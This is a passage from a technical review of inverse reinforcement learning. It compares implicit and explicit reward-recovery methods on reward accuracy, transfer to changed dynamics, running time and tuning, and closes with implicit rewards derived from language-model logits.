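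The errors in the Q-value and the next soft value may not cancel enough for the recovered reward to be accurate. If these errors are independent, and both they and the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the true and recovered rewards is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1 + 0.99^2} = 0.58$. This is close to IQ-Learn's average of 0.53 in the six-task comparison, though that could be a coincidence.

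Good imitation does not rule out such errors. If all the Q-values in a state are off by the same amount, the error only adds a shaping term to the reward, so neither retraining a policy nor measuring the STARC distance would reveal it.

In Kang and colleagues' bus experiment with 50 trajectories, GLADIUS's Q-values for keeping the engine at mileages 1 to 5 were too low by 0.3 to 0.6, or about 1% at most. Errors of that size could make the reward wrong by more than 1. The actual reward errors were no larger than 0.16 because the Q-values for the next states were also too low, so the errors largely cancelled.

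The errors barely canceled at mileage 10, where data were scarce and GLADIUS estimated the upkeep as 13.7 instead of 10. Its Q-value for keeping the engine there was 4.15 too low. In the states that follow, replacement is by far the better choice, so the soft value depends almost entirely on the Q-value of replacement, which was only 0.50 too low. The reward error is therefore $-4.15 + 0.95 \times 0.50 = -3.68$, or 37% of the true reward, although the Q-value was off by only 7%.

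In an explicit method, errors pass from the reward to the Q-values. A constant error in the reward adds up over future steps and becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large in the Q-values, which is 20 times at the discount factor in the bus problem. On the same 50 trajectories, ML-IRL's reward for keeping the engine at mileage 1 was wrong by 0.04 and its reward for replacing it by 0.22, while its Q-values for these two actions were wrong by 2.6 and 2.7. GLADIUS's Q-values were more accurate, with errors of about 0.5 for both actions. The anchor made GLADIUS's replacement reward almost exact, but its reward for keeping the engine at mileage 1 was wrong by 0.07. At mileage 10, the correct linear form helped ML-IRL, which estimated the cost of keeping the engine as 9.59.

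## Whether recovered rewards hold when the environment changes

The comparisons so far tested each reward under the dynamics it was learned in. Reward transfer is harder because a new policy has to learn from the old reward after the dynamics change, as in the taxi planner example when the bridge closes. Garg and colleagues concede that IQ-Learn is weak here because its rewards "depend on the environment dynamics, preventing trivial use on reward transfer settings". The old dynamics can enter a reward in two ways, and only one of them is specific to implicit methods.

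### How the old dynamics get into the reward

IQ-Learn computes the reward of a transition as $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. Suppose a user applies this formula to transitions from a new environment with dynamics $P'$. The average reward for an action is then

$$\tilde r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P'(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')].$$

Adding the discounted expected soft value under $P'$ to this reward gives back $Q(s,a)$, so the old Q-function also solves the soft Bellman equation in the new environment. An agent trained on this reward with the same discount therefore learns exactly the old policy, even if the original Q-function was perfect. After the bridge closes, the agent would head for it as often as a cloned policy does.

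The user can avoid this by averaging over next states under the old dynamics and storing the result as a fixed function of the state and action. The explicit reward model that Garg and colleagues suggest training from a finished Q-function would be such a function.

A stored reward can still fail. Like any reward that fits the demonstrations, it can differ from the true one by a shaping term, $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[c(s')]$, which contains the old dynamics $P$. Under $P'$ the shaping no longer cancels, and what remains is an error of

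$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P'}[c(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[c(s')]\big).$$

In the two-state world with swapped actions, an agent trained on IQ-Learn's stored reward (with a very weak penalty) goes to B with probability 0.43. Training on the true reward gives 0.62, and the cloned policy gives 0.38.

This error also affects explicit methods if the reward network takes the action as an input, because such a network can represent any shaped version of the true reward. Chen and colleagues argue that learning a reward directly avoids entangling it with the dynamics, but it avoids only the problem with IQ-Learn's transition formula.

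If the new dynamics shift at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability to different next states, the error is at most $\gamma\delta$ times the range of the shaping term $c$. Even a small shift can therefore matter if that range is large. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a range of 100, shifting 1% of the probability can change a reward by 0.99.

### An ant with two disabled legs

Zeng and colleagues compared four methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, giving each method one expert trajectory from a healthy ant. In the reward-transfer test, each method learned a reward on the healthy ant, and that reward was then used to train a new policy on an ant with two disabled legs. In the data-transfer test, each method used the healthy ant's trajectory but trained on the disabled ant from the start.

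| Method | Reward depends on | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | state and action | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL | state, with a separate shaping term | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL | state | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| ML-IRL | state | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| Soft actor-critic with the true reward | – | 320.15 | 320.15 |

In the reward-transfer test, ML-IRL reached 59% of the score obtained with the true reward, f-IRL 49% and AIRL 41%. IQ-Learn's reward was useless. If that reward came from applying the transition formula to the disabled ant's own movements, retraining on it could at best have reproduced the healthy ant's policy.

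The test shows that IQ-Learn's usual reward transfers badly, but it doesn't show that having a separate reward model makes the difference. ML-IRL and f-IRL both used state-only rewards, so they differed from IQ-Learn in their inputs as well as in being explicit. Zeng and colleagues tested a state-action version of ML-IRL on imitation but not on transfer. In Fu and colleagues' earlier version of the experiment, AIRL's reward transferred when it depended only on the state and failed when it could also depend on the action. This suggests that the inputs matter a great deal, even among explicit methods.

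Zeng and colleagues also found IQ-Learn's training unstable. They couldn't match its published imitation scores on the standard Ant and Humanoid tasks, so they quoted those scores instead. A badly trained Q-function may therefore explain part of IQ-Learn's failure on the disabled ant. They also report no measure of spread for the transfer scores, so the 31-point gap between ML-IRL and f-IRL may not mean much.

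To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the reward type, someone could run IQ-Learn and ML-IRL on the disabled ant, each with a state-only and a state-action reward, and store IQ-Learn's reward before changing the ant.

ML-IRL and f-IRL both scored more than 30 points higher with data transfer, where they learned the reward again on the disabled ant, than when they reused the old reward. This is probably because the disabled ant reaches states the healthy one never did, where the old reward network had no training. So a user who still has the demonstrations and can train in the new environment may do better to repeat the IRL than to reuse the old reward.

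AIRL did much worse on data transfer than on reward transfer. Its classifier compares the reward with the learner's probability of taking the expert's actions, so those actions influence training even if the final reward ignores them. This may explain the low score, because a healthy ant's leg movements are poor examples for an ant that can't use two of its legs. IQ-Learn has the same difficulty, since its objective directly rewards copying the expert's actions.

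### IQ-Learn with a state-only reward

Implicit methods can learn state-only rewards as well. Garg and colleagues modify the IQ-Learn objective by keeping the expert's states but drawing the actions from the learner:

$$\max_{Q}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^{\pi_E}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_Q(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)].$$

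The program treats the action probabilities $\pi_Q$ in the first term as fixed when it computes the gradient. In the original objective, the best reward for a state and action depends on how often the learner visits that pair compared with the expert. In the program's version, the learner's action probabilities appear on both sides of this comparison and cancel, so the best reward depends only on how often the learner and the expert visit the state. Every action in a state therefore gets the same reward.

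In the two-state world, this version with a very weak penalty would in principle recover the true reward up to a constant. An agent trained on the stored reward would then cope with the swapped actions. This version changes only the inputs, and IQ-Learn still has no separate reward model during training.

With this change, the program needs a simulator or a model of the dynamics, because it depends on where the learner's actions would lead from the expert's states, and the demonstrations show only where the expert's own actions led. Garg and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the training steadily improves the match between the learner's and the expert's state visits (with a bonus for entropy). But the proof requires $\varphi$ never to decrease, which excludes their main chi-squared penalty.

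The state-only version imitated well on simple tasks when it had enough data. On Hopper it scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten, compared with about 3,530 for the expert. On LunarLander it scored 20 with one demonstration and 220 with ten. In a maze, the recovered reward was high on every side of the target, as a reward for being near the target should be. Garg and colleagues didn't change the dynamics in any of these tests, so the results don't show whether the reward transfers.

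### Shifted starts, moving targets and wind

Garg and colleagues tested standard IQ-Learn under two other kinds of change. In one, the expert started LunarLander near the top centre of the screen and the learner started near the top-left corner. The offline learner behaved randomly and tended to fly off the screen. The online learner moved to the centre and then landed as the expert did, scoring 250 on average with ten demonstrations. Penalising rewards on the learner's own states as well as the expert's helped.

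The other test used a robot arm that had to reach a target in a new position each episode. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 325 offline and 735 online, while the expert scored about 990. With 50 demonstrations, online IQ-Learn scored 926, compared with 440 for GAIL and 325 for behavioural cloning.

These results show that IQ-Learn can generalise to new starts and targets if it can train in the new setting. But the physics stayed the same, and the online learner still had the demonstrations while it trained. No one trained a new agent on a reward that had already been recovered. The tests are therefore closer to reusing demonstrations than to reusing a reward, and they don't conflict with the limitation that Garg and colleagues describe.

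Chen and colleagues learned a reward with PIRO in ordinary LunarLander, then added random wind and trained a new policy on the finished reward. They show pictures of individual landings and call the policy generally robust, while noting some failures. They give no scores and no comparison with another method. They also don't show how the original policy copes with the same wind, so it's hard to know how much the transferred reward contributed. In a separate experiment on a 7-by-7 grid, they recovered a state-only reward that closely matched the true one, but the dynamics didn't change.

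The PIRO experiment is evidence that an explicit reward can still work after one change in dynamics, but it can't show that an implicit reward would have done worse.

### When theory guarantees transfer

Fu and colleagues' conditions for AIRL are that the true reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has a single outcome, and the states are linked. When these conditions hold, the recovered reward is correct up to a constant, so it works under any dynamics.

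In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) report that their earlier work shows exact transfer to every environment in even a small neighbourhood of dynamics requires identifying the reward up to a constant.

Watching experts in two environments can achieve this too, because it leaves open only those changes to the reward that count as shaping in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test for whether anything other than a constant remains:

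$$\mathrm{rank}\,\big[\,E - \gamma P^0,\ \ E - \gamma P^1\,\big] = 2n - 1.$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $P^0$ and $P^1$ are the two environments' transition matrices, and $E$ is a matrix that copies the value assigned to each state to all of that state's actions. Every possible shaping term in an environment is a linear combination of the columns of $E - \gamma P$. The two environments have $2n$ columns between them, and both sets can produce a constant, so their combined rank can't exceed $2n - 1$. If it reaches that limit, the only shaping terms the environments share are constants. The original and swapped two-state worlds pass this test because their combined rank is 3, the limit for $n = 2$.

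This test assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with an example that passing it can mean very little when the data are finite. The example again has two states, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and a discount of 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is A with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in A raises it by a small amount $\beta$.

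The agent barely controls where it goes, so both experts act almost at random. The reversed reward, $-1$ in B, explains their behaviour almost as well as the true one. The rank test still passes for every $\beta$ above zero.

Now suppose that in a new environment the agent can stay in A or move to B, and can never leave B. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two states, but this version reproduces the paper's result.) At each step in A, an agent with the reversed reward has about a 96% chance of staying there. Its expected discounted reward plus entropy, averaged over the two starting states, is 4.81 below the best possible value of 16.2. Requiring a state-only reward wouldn't have prevented this, since the true and reversed rewards both depend only on the state.

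Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two environments' sets of shaping terms are. Constants belong to both sets, so one angle is always zero. The smallest remaining angle shows how close the environments come to sharing another shaping term. It is 53 degrees for the original and swapped two-state worlds at a discount of 0.5, but 0.4 degrees for the counterexample with $\beta = 0.01$. With such a small angle, an observer would need extremely accurate policies to rule out the wrong reward.

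A reward learned from at least two experts provably transfers approximately to any dynamics if the training environments are different enough and the reward explains each expert well enough. With a single expert, approximate transfer is guaranteed only to dynamics close to the original. PIRO's success in the wind may be an example of this if the wind changed the dynamics only slightly. In that case, it is little evidence of how well the reward would transfer under larger changes, such as losing two legs.

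### Choosing where to watch the expert

If the training environments matter this much, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner pick from a fixed list of dynamics for each new batch of demonstrations. This suits settings where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, such as a driving simulator, where each demonstration takes a skilled driver's time.

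The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's temperature is known. It works in two phases:

1. Collect demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best policy there would respond to changes in the weights, and compare this with what the earlier demonstrations have already established. Ask for the next demonstrations where the most information remains, then update the weights and repeat.

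If a change in the reward weights wouldn't affect behaviour in an environment, demonstrations there provide no information about that change, however many the expert gives. The same calculation bounds the loss from transfer. An environment is risky if its best policy depends heavily on parts of the reward that the data have barely tested. The method therefore collects demonstrations in environments where its bound on the loss is highest.

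Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. For dynamics outside the list, some error can remain no matter how much data is collected from the listed environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

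### What each approach needs

Learning from several environments is easier with an explicit reward. The same reward has a different soft Q-function in each environment, so an implicit method would need one Q-function per environment and a constraint that makes their implied rewards agree. An explicit method can train one reward network on all the demonstrations, with a separate policy for each environment. An explicit reward is also easier to restrict so that it depends only on the state.

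These are good reasons to prefer an explicit method for transfer. But if an explicit reward depends on actions and is learned from one environment without normalisation, it is no more guaranteed to transfer than a reward computed with IQ-Learn under the old dynamics and then stored.

Staged methods can work with one environment if their anchor is correct, and they can capture preferences between actions, which a state-only reward misses. If the anchor is wrong, the reward fails under new dynamics like any other shaped reward. The user also has to update the reward if the change affects more than the dynamics. For example, a new price for bus engines changes the reward for replacing one.

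Demonstrations from a second environment can reveal a wrong anchor, even if there are too few to fit a reward. The user can train a policy in that environment on the recovered reward and check how well the policy predicts the expert's choices.

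## What each approach costs and how well its policies perform

Implicit methods make reward transfer harder, so people usually choose them for efficiency. Zeng and colleagues call IQ-Learn computationally efficient but say it sacrifices the accuracy of the reward. If they are right, users must choose between speed and reward accuracy, though speed is only one kind of efficiency. A method may need few demonstrations but many hours of computing, or it may run quickly only after weeks of tuning.

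### Demonstrations and environment steps

In 2021, Garg and colleagues reported that IQ-Learn reached 93% to 100% of the expert's score on five simulated MuJoCo robots after a single demonstration. GAIL ranged from 4% to 92% on the same robots. In an offline test on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, IQ-Learn matched the expert even with only every 20th step of the demonstration.

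On Atari video games, IQ-Learn converged after about 300,000 environment steps using 20 demonstrations. Garg and colleagues describe this as three times faster than Q-learning methods, which take over a million steps. But those methods learn from the game's real score and have no expert to imitate, so the speedup doesn't show how IQ-Learn compares with other ways of learning from demonstrations. On a scale from random play to expert play, SQIL, which does use demonstrations, scored between a seventh and a third as much as IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn beat the expert at Qbert, 12,940 to 11,496, but fell short at BeamRider, 3,025 to 4,295.

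ML-IRL uses far more experience than IQ-Learn for each change to the reward. Its program runs ten episodes to train the policy and five more to compare with the expert before each reward update. On Half-Cheetah, where an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, that is 15,000 steps per update. Zeng and colleagues recorded scores after two million steps, so the reward had changed at most about 200 times. IQ-Learn's implied reward changes with every update to the Q-function.

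Testing with a single demonstration also puts some methods at a disadvantage. On Ant, increasing the number of demonstrations from one to ten raised GAIL's score from 1,154 to 4,234 and ML-IRL's from 4,984 to 5,012, which cut ML-IRL's lead from 3,830 points to 778. On Humanoid, the extra demonstrations barely helped GAIL, which stayed more than 2,000 points behind ML-IRL.

### The same methods in different hands

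The table compares scores from three tests that each used one demonstration. Garg and colleagues ran the 2021 test, Zeng and colleagues the 2022 test, and Chen and colleagues, who developed PIRO, the 2025 test.

| Test | Policy | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Expert | 3,533 | 5,098 | 5,275 | 4,700 | 5,313 |
| 2021 | IQ-Learn | 3,546 | 5,077 | 5,134 | 4,363 | 5,227 |
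| 2021 | GAIL | 3,253 | 3,080 | 4,014 | 2,299 | 233 |
| 2022 | Expert | 3,593 | 5,098 | 5,344 | 5,926 | 5,351 |
| 2022 | IQ-Learn | 2,981 | 4,176 | 3,961 | – | – |
| 2022 | GAIL | 2,816 | 3,302 | 1,113 | 1,154 | 3,016 |
| 2022 | f-IRL | 3,075 | 4,376 | 4,464 | 4,572 | 5,244 |
| 2022 | ML-IRL (state-action) | 3,122 | 4,087 | 4,505 | 4,984 | 5,241 |
| 2025 | Expert | 3,633 | 12,266 | 5,525 | 5,926 | 5,501 |
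| 2025 | IQ-Learn | 3,425 | 3,826 | 3,023 | 3,590 | 1,848 |
| 2025 | GAIL | 3,536 | 1,299 | 4,158 | 997 | 508 |
| 2025 | f-IRL | 362 | −1 | 244 | 980 | 470 |
| 2025 | ML-IRL | 3,316 | 11,873 | 4,795 | 5,383 | 5,573 |
| 2025 | PIRO | 3,362 | 12,587 | 5,644 | 5,967 | 5,955 |

IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid when its developers ran it and 1,848 when PIRO's developers did. Its 2022 cells for Ant and Humanoid are blank because Zeng and colleagues could not match its published scores there and reprinted them instead. The reprinted scores are hard to compare with ML-IRL's because the two methods learned from different experts. On Ant, IQ-Learn scored 4,363, which is 93% of its own expert's score but only 74% of the score of the stronger expert Zeng and colleagues used. ML-IRL scored higher, at 4,984, but reached only 84% of the score of that stronger expert, which it learned from.

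f-IRL's scores changed even more. It scored 4,572 on Ant in 2022 and 980 in 2025, which is about what a simulated ant earns by standing still for 1,000 steps. On the other four robots in 2025, it scored a tenth of the expert's score or less. Chen and colleagues say that they used the same demonstrations as the f-IRL and ML-IRL papers and standardised only batch sizes and training steps. But their Half-Cheetah expert scores 12,266, compared with 5,098 for Zeng and colleagues', so on that robot, at least, the demonstrations seem to differ.

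Even behavioural cloning, given ten demonstrations on Walker, scored 3,730 in Garg and colleagues' test and 451 in Zeng and colleagues'. Cloning doesn't learn a reward or use reinforcement learning, which can make training unstable, so differences in the data, the networks or the length of training can change a score eightfold by themselves.

Network size and learning rate may also explain part of IQ-Learn's failure on the ant with two disabled legs. Zeng and colleagues gave every method in that test networks with two layers of 64 units and a learning rate of 0.003. Garg and colleagues had used 256 units per layer and found that a policy learning rate of 0.00003, a hundred times lower, worked well in complex environments.

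ML-IRL held up best, reaching 87% to 101% of the expert's score in the 2025 test, slightly better than in its own developers' test. But PIRO is built on ML-IRL, so PIRO's developers were probably better able to get ML-IRL working than f-IRL or IQ-Learn.

PIRO had the best score on four of the five robots. It also led on three mazes that a simulated ant has to cross, scoring 25.7 on the smallest, where the next best method scored 11.9 and the expert 35.6. Its lead over ML-IRL is hard to explain. Chen and colleagues list one policy round and one reward step per iteration for every task. A single reward step starts from the old reward, where the penalty on changing the reward is zero and has no effect on the step. With those settings, PIRO is the same algorithm as ML-IRL. Either the listed settings are incomplete or the lead comes from details such as network size.

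Chen and colleagues also tested PIRO on twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo. The learner chose among 15 behaviours and 10 moves between zones of the enclosure. Because the true reward was unknown, they compared how often simulated and real meerkats visited each zone. PIRO had the lowest error, but IQ-Learn and AIRL also did well, even though AIRL had scored just 14 on Hopper in the same paper.

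### Running time

IQ-Learn avoids the nested loops of maximum-entropy IRL and was more than three times as fast on the small grid world where the two methods recovered similar rewards. But newer explicit methods have also removed the inner loop, so they are the more relevant comparison.

In the PIRO paper, AIRL took 5–8 seconds per iteration, IQ-Learn 7–57, f-IRL 16–85, ML-IRL 93–166 and PIRO 96–178. These figures don't measure how long each method takes to produce a good policy. AIRL's iterations were fast, but most of its policies were poor. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO makes up for its slow iterations by converging sooner, but they measure convergence in environment steps, so it's unclear how many hours it takes.

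Chen and colleagues timed whole training runs when they tested LFIRL, their staged method. Every method had the same step budget and ran with no other jobs competing for the hardware. The table gives the training times in hours for five of the six tasks.

| Method | Small maze | Large maze | Kitchen | Push-T | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL, including its diffusion policy | 0.43 | 1.80 | 1.87 | 0.62 | 1.71 |
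| AIRL | 1.38 | 6.88 | 9.55 | 1.57 | 4.83 |
| DRAIL | 1.70 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 7.50 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 3.09 | 5.52 | 6.83 | 2.10 | 6.53 |
| ValueDICE | 4.66 | 5.17 | 5.91 | 5.30 | 4.71 |
| CLARE | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.80 | 3.20 | 3.79 |
| DIFO | 2.47 | 7.73 | 7.40 | 4.05 | 10.83 |
| IQ-Learn | 6.88 | 10.88 | 13.72 | 8.55 | 14.88 |
| ML-IRL | 9.76 | 13.33 | 18.42 | 9.50 | 18.52 |

IQ-Learn took 10% to 30% less time than ML-IRL but longer than every other method in the table. On the small maze, it took five times as long as AIRL. ValueDICE, the other implicit method, was faster than IQ-Learn on every task, so implicit methods are not always as slow as IQ-Learn.

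LFIRL runs much faster than IQ-Learn, even though it trains five networks on these tasks and IQ-Learn trains only two. This is because LFIRL finishes each stage before starting the next, whereas IQ-Learn keeps adjusting two networks that depend on each other.

Chen and colleagues attribute LFIRL's speed to this sequence rather than to working offline. The other offline methods were slower than LFIRL, but working offline also saves a lot of time. Offline ML-IRL took 22% to 41% as long as the online version.

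The hours for LFIRL don't include the time needed to collect the reference policy's recordings or to train a new policy on the finished reward. A user who only needs imitation might be able to stop after training the diffusion policy, which takes 0.15 of the 0.43 hours on the small maze.

A fixed step budget also obscures the advantage of a method that learns a good policy early and could have stopped. This matters for IQ-Learn because one of its main claimed advantages was needing few environment steps. A fairer test would measure the hours each method needs to reach, say, 90% of the expert's score.

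### Tuning

These timings exclude the search for good settings. For IQ-Learn, Garg and colleagues found that the main setting to tune was the weight on entropy, which they set to 0.01 on the robots and as low as 0.0001 on Atari. They also found the Wasserstein version harder to stabilise on complex tasks, and left it out of their online results.

Chen and colleagues found that PIRO's performance varied little when the two factors that adjust its penalty were between 1 and 2. On CartPole, the oversized constant from the theory is about 111,000, and the resulting policy scored 19, roughly what random actions achieve, compared with 314 for the adjustable version.

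LFIRL's performance depends on how much noise its first stage adds to the expert's actions and on the margin between good and altered actions. On the small maze, its success rate fell from 98% to 87% with four times the default noise, and to 68% with eight times.

Researchers can see these effects because they know the true reward. Someone applying IRL to a real expert usually doesn't know it, so they have to tune by checking how well the policy predicts held-out demonstrations, and this check can't reveal reward shaping.

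### Planning less far ahead

Lowering the discount factor saves computation because the learner plans less far ahead than the expert did. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) show in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can also improve the policy when demonstrations are scarce. A longer horizon allows more policies to be optimal under some reward, which gives the learner more ways to overfit.

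Their main theorem expresses this as a sum of two errors. Write $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the expert's horizon and $\hat H$ for the shorter one the learner uses. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value lost by following the learned policy is, with high probability, at most

$$2c\,\hat H^2 + (H - \hat H), \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(|\mathcal{S}|\,|\Pi|/2\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded expert actions, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that can be optimal at the learner's horizon, and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The term with $\hat H^2$ covers errors from fitting a reward to too little data, and the other term covers the loss from using a short horizon.

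If $c$ stays fixed, the bound is smallest at $\hat H = 1/(4c)$, so four times as much data justifies planning twice as far ahead. But the bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a horizon in practice. With 1,000 recorded actions, a logarithm of 10 and a true discount of 0.99, it is smallest at a horizon of about 3.5 steps, where it guarantees a loss of at most 98.2 out of a possible 100.

The experiments in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* are more persuasive. They used cross-validation to choose among 20 candidate discounts drawn from below the true one. On four tasks, the chosen discount consistently gave better policies than the true discount, and did almost as well as one chosen using all the expert data.

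The saving in computation is less certain. A fit at a discount of 0.9 takes about a tenth as many inner-loop passes as a fit at 0.99. But trying 20 discounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.99 takes about 93% as many passes as one fit at 0.99, even if each candidate needs only one fit. This search cancels nearly all the saving unless the user already has a rough idea of the right horizon.

Xu and colleagues judge a reward by the policy it produces when the learner plans with the shorter horizon. A reward that produces a better policy by this test isn't necessarily closer to the true one. Skalse and Abate proved that even a small error in the assumed discount can lead an observer to infer a reward almost unrelated to the expert's, so shortening the horizon is risky for anyone who wants to interpret the reward or reuse it elsewhere.

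They tested a linear-programming method and maximum-entropy IRL, so it isn't clear how much IQ-Learn or ML-IRL would benefit from a shorter horizon. A shorter horizon might also help IQ-Learn by making its reward more accurate, because Q-values are about ten times smaller at a discount of 0.9 than at 0.99, and the same percentage error in them adds about a tenth as much error to the reward. But the horizon can be too short. When Garg and colleagues set IQ-Learn's discount to 0 on CartPole, training became unstable and the score fell sharply, while at 0.99 it converged. They didn't test any values in between.

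### One trade-off or several

Zeng and colleagues' description of IQ-Learn is fair when the alternative is ML-IRL. In the LFIRL test, IQ-Learn was faster than ML-IRL, but its rewards were less accurate. However, it was also slower than AIRL on all five tasks in the table, and its rewards were less accurate than AIRL's. The choice between implicit and explicit methods is therefore not a simple tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

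AIRL runs quickly but did badly on most robots when given one demonstration. Sapora and colleagues got good results from it with 200. Offline ML-IRL saves computing time and needs no new experience, but its rewards were the least accurate of the nine methods. LFIRL was the fastest and had the most accurate rewards on average, but it had 2,000 demonstrations for each maze and did worse with fewer. A lab with a good simulator and one demonstration might therefore prefer ML-IRL despite its long running time, while a lab with thousands of demonstrations and little computing power has more reason to try LFIRL.

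## Implicit and explicit reward models in language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model can recover a reward implicitly, by computing it from the model's own probabilities, or explicitly, by training a separate network to score responses. Some of the evidence on these methods comes from demonstrations, which are example responses for the model to imitate. But most direct comparisons of the two methods use preference data, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses.

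### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The episode ends when the model picks an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Each action therefore has one known outcome, and the only missing part of the decision problem is the reward.

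At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax of the logits gives the next-token probabilities. This is the same form as the maximum-entropy policy, so the logits can serve as a soft Q-function. Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation gives the reward for writing token $a$:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

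Over a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the soft values cancel in pairs. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so only the log probabilities affect the ranking. If the model gives one response a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, the first response's reward is higher by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

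The usual shaping ambiguity still affects the rewards of individual tokens, but it disappears when we compare complete responses to the same prompt.

### IQ-Learn on demonstrations

Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses is behavioural cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the offline IQ-Learn objective, which adds a penalty on the squared implied reward. The penalty links the logits at one token to those at the next, so training partly accounts for what follows each token.

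The experiments used T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters for summarising news and solving school maths problems, and a small PaLM 2 model for summarisation, maths and translation. IQ-Learn gave small gains in task performance over cloning and larger gains in the diversity of the T5 models' responses. It also resisted overfitting on the smallest summarisation datasets. Each update took 4% to 44% longer than a cloning update, depending on model size. GAIL, the adversarial alternative, had to start from a cloned T5 model and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

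Letting the model also learn from its own samples increased diversity but barely improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest the performance gain was small because the model can only append text, so it can't return exactly to the state it was in before a mistake. Even if it writes a correction, the mistake remains part of the state.

They had no true reward to compare with, so they measured the rank correlation between each response's total implied reward and standard task scores. The implied rewards came from the version that also trained on the model's own samples.

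| Task | Score | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | overlap with the reference's words | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | overlap with the reference's phrases | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Maths | correct final answer, with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first two scores measure similarity to a reference text, and this version of IQ-Learn learns by contrasting reference texts with the model's own. A high correlation with those scores therefore shows that the reward recognises text like the demonstrations. Correctness in maths is closer to an independent goal, and the reward correlated only weakly with it. The cloning figures may also understate the reward information in the cloned model's probabilities, because the correlation covers responses to different prompts, and cloning doesn't determine the prompt term $V(x)$.

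### Rewards from next-token training

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compute a reward from a language model's logits without the extra training. They call it the endogenous reward, and it is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term. The extra training is unnecessary because IQ-Learn's offline objective, without its penalty, is the likelihood of the demonstrations, which the logits of any model trained on next-token prediction already maximise.

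On RM-Bench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the endogenous reward scored 70.2% using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best of the four trained reward models listed scored 70.1%. The endogenous reward beat that model on chat (84.7% to 69.5%) but did worse on maths, code and safety. Qwen's developers had also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences, so the result doesn't show what next-token prediction achieves by itself.

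The method assumes that text becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. If a misconception is more common in the training data than the correct explanation, the misconception gets the higher reward. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on its own reward could amplify its biases.

They also prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward can improve the model. Their bound on the loss grows with the square of the response length for cloning, but only in proportion to the length after this further training. This result leaves out the entropy bonus. With the bonus, the original model is already the best policy for the endogenous reward, so the gain must come from concentrating on the most probable responses.

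In their experiment, this raised a maths model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. They gave the penalty for moving away from the original model a weight of only 0.01. If the reward is the plain log probability, the ideal solution under that penalty raises each response's original probability to the power of 101 and rescales the results to sum to one. That helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right.

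Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from the same equivalence but found that the log-policy reward works badly in practice. Every token's log probability is zero or negative, so a model can raise its total by writing less. They therefore subtract the log probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

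They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on this reward with the same prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the further-trained models' responses beat the fine-tuned models' responses 55% to 67% of the time across three benchmarks. Training on the log-policy reward without the subtraction gave win rates of 40% to 51%, so it mostly made the models worse.

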